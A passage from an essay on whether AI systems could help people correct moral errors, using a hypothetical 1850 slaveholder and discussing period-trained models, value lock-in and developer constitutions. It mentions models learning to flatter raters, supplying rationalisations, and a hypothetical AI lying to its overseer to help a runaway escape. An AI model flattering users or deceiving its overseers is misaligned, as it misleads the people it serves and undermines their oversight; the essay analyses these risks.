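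Gathering facts is another strength. In 1839 Theodore Weld and the sisters Angelina and Sarah Grimké published *American Slavery As It Is*, compiled partly from thousands of Southern newspapers. Slaveholders advertising for runaways had identified them by their scars, brands and missing teeth, and the book quoted these advertisements as evidence of how slaveholders treated people. A system could collect such material in minutes. However, the planter already had access to these facts because he read those newspapers, and the book made far more impression in the North.

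Appealing to sympathy is more doubtful. A system could retell the experiences of enslaved people, and in Kalla and Broockman's trials, hearing about someone else's experience reduced prejudice where argument alone had not. But a system trained on the books and newspapers of 1850 would have learned about slaves largely from what their masters wrote, so it could easily produce a moving account of a contented slave. Passing on the testimony of people who had escaped would be much safer than speaking for them.

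A private conversation doesn't change what a man's neighbours will think of him, so it does little to ease his fear of losing honour. The system might help if many planters had doubts and let it report how many did. They could then act together, as families did when they pledged not to bind their daughters' feet. If few had doubts, the same report would discourage those few.

The system does not by itself change anyone's interests. It could work out how to run a plantation on wages or what compensation would cost, and this might matter if Pleasants is right that people tolerated slavery because they couldn't imagine doing without it. But it could also help a planter get more cotton from his slaves.

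It gives the enslaved no power either. The planter can close the conversation, but he couldn't ignore a strike at harvest time. Automation might even weaken resistance, because a strike in the cane fields loses its force if machines can cut the cane. The system could put some pressure on him by refusing to help him hunt a runaway, but he could retrain it.

### Models trained on old texts

Several groups have trained language models only on old texts, which makes the overseer of 1850 a little less hypothetical. These models tend to have their period's prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports what two Polish models trained on pre-1918 texts wrote when given the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller model produced the stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic study and made up contradictory statistics. This is only one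 sample from each model, but it shows that a system can make an old prejudice look more respectable. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) similarly warns that its classical Chinese model reproduces old views of gender, ethnicity and social rank.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people in Britain and the United States talk to an AI model and predict its moral judgments. About half the participants used a current model. The others used talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English texts from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*). One item concerned a married woman who takes a job although her husband can support her.

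Participants who talked to the old model often noticed that it endorsed equality in general but not for particular groups, and they challenged it. Afterwards, their average rating of how much people a century ago had valued being kind and honest fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. But they were not significantly more likely than the other group to say they had reconsidered their own values, although one participant wondered which of today's beliefs would shock future generations.

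So people readily made an internal critique of 1930, but they already knew the answers and gave up nothing by agreeing. The study did not test whether they could do the same for their own time. It also measured opinions only minutes after the conversation, and the two models differed in much more than the date of their texts.

Models trained only on old texts could provide a better test of the check. Researchers could choose a recognised moral error, run the five steps on a model whose texts stop before the reform, and count how often it revises towards the later view and how often away from it. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable candidate, trained on about 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from 1700 to 1913. Its texts end too late to test slavery but early enough to test women's suffrage in Britain and at the national level in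 the United States. No one seems to have published such a test yet.

Even a good result would need careful interpretation, because later knowledge gets into these models. Luo and colleagues report that talkie could name the American president of 1936. Training texts can contain library stamps and other modern additions, and some developers use a current model to teach an old one to hold a conversation. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by building the answers in their training examples almost entirely from words in the historical sources. The training texts for a model with a 1913 cutoff would also include suffragist writing, so the model might repeat the suffragists' conclusion without having reasoned its way there. It also has no income or reputation to protect, so it doesn't face the main obstacle in the planter's case.

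### Predicting where values are going

Another approach is to learn the pattern of past moral change and continue it. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected texts from 1221 to 2022 and used them to tune two sizes of Llama 3 for each of nine centuries. These models stood in for the people of each century. Other AI systems then had to keep up with the changing values, predict later ones, or interact with the simulated people without holding back their progress.

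Some of the methods kept relearning current values and others extrapolated from the trend, but neither kind was consistently better. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and say that their models had limited ability to reflect historical trends. Almost all the texts were in English, and a modern language model had cleaned them and put older passages into modern English. Llama had also already been trained on modern texts. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that tuning a modern model on old prose can produce text that fools an automated judge but not human readers. This is one reason to train models on old texts from the start, as the makers of talkie and the 1913 model later did.

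A deeper difficulty with using a trend as a guide is that it treats later values as better. The prediction task rewards a system for matching the values of later centuries. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of progress, but this scoring rule seems to imply one. An overseer in 1850 would have seen Southern opinion move from Patrick Henry's embarrassment about slavery to Thornwell's confident defence of it. A system that continued this trend would have predicted, and perhaps taught, an even stronger defence.

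Qiu and colleagues also briefly suggest using AI for moral philosophy. They hope that reasoning could produce new moral concepts, whereas learning from past data might only amplify existing ones.

### When the overseer hears his own opinion back

A system can also make an error harder to correct by repeating it to the people it came from. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI adviser and a group of users who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes their own observations. The adviser combines the users' beliefs and reports back, and they treat its report as independent evidence. They therefore count their own opinions twice, and the adviser then learns from their updated beliefs.

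Let *n* be the number of users, *a* the weight the adviser gives to each user's stated belief, and *b* the weight each user gives to the adviser's. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full. The group is certain not to settle on the truth if

*n* × *a* × *b* > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1. Raising both weights to 0.2 makes the product 4, and the users become increasingly confident in a wrong answer. The formula may overstate how easily lock-in happens, since people might trust an adviser less when it draws on a larger crowd. But the users in the model keep making new observations of the truth, while the planter and his friends had no comparable way to observe whether slavery was wrong.

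The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT models over a year. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages took a downward turn after each of three model updates. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed downwards after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary. People can also discuss fewer ideas without converging on false ones.

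The planter risks mistaking the system's agreement for a second opinion. Because he trained it, its approval of slavery mostly reflects his own view. The check reduces this risk by exposing conflicts among his own views, but only if he doesn't also reward the system for resolving them in his favour.

### Cheaper reflection and better excuses

On the hopeful view, people make moral errors partly because careful thought takes time and effort. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) describe how a moral judgment can fall short by leaving out some of those affected or by following the consequences too few steps ahead. A person with limited time has to choose between considering more of those affected and looking further ahead. A system with more computing power could do better on both, so they recommend building systems whose moral reasoning grows with their resources, instead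 of training them to copy human judgments.

This would help an overseer who means well but has overlooked someone. But Kanwal and colleagues define progress as doing better as measured by a fixed moral objective. The planter's objective was itself the problem because it gave slaves' freedom little or no weight, and more computing power would help him pursue that objective more efficiently.

The pessimistic view is that the same AI systems will supply better excuses. In 1850 a planter who wanted a learned defence of slavery needed someone like Thornwell to write it, whereas an AI system could have written one for each planter.

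An experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gives some support to this worry. They trained a small model to argue about moral dilemmas, with the model itself judging which of its arguments were best. Its verdicts became steadier. Reversing the order of two options changed its answer to ambiguous cases 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% afterwards. But its judgment did not improve. It accepted the user's framing of a personal problem slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%) and matched fewer fables to the right moral (53.4%, down from 56.5%). De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that consistency checks would hide this weakness, and that the method could produce persuasive rationalisations for a verdict chosen in advance. A larger model might respond differently.

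Both views can be right about different overseers. Overseers who want to find their own errors can now do so more easily, while those who want an excuse can get a better one. The usual training methods make excuses more likely, because people tend to rate flattering answers more highly, and a system trained on their ratings will learn to flatter.

Developers have begun to discuss moral error in the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models treats ethics as an open subject of inquiry, and the company says it does not want the models' ethics to be limited by its own mistakes or those of the present time. If a model reaches a better moral view than people have, Anthropic hopes it will use legitimate argument to help them see it. But the constitution also asks models to behave conventionally by default and, for now,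 to put human oversight ahead of their own ethical judgment. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models from steering users to advance the models' own agenda.

A system that followed Anthropic's rules in 1850 could have argued with a planter and declined to help him catch a runaway slave, but it could not have lied to him to help the runaway escape. That restriction could have done the runaway great harm. Anthropic accepts such harms because training can go wrong and people can't yet verify whether a model's values are good enough to trust.

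The rule against steering is difficult to apply to the check. Most people have more inconsistencies than they could discuss, so whoever chooses which ones to raise has considerable influence over the views they reach. If the system raised only the conflict over marriage, it would lead the planter to favor a milder form of slavery. If it raised only the conflict over the African trade, he might come to agree with Yancey.

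One remedy is to let the people affected choose some of the cases. This fits Anderson's and Kitcher's view that everyone a practice affects should have a say in judging it. Frederick Douglass would have known what to ask the planter, but the planter would have had to agree to answer, and he lived in a state where a crowd had already burned abolitionist pamphlets.
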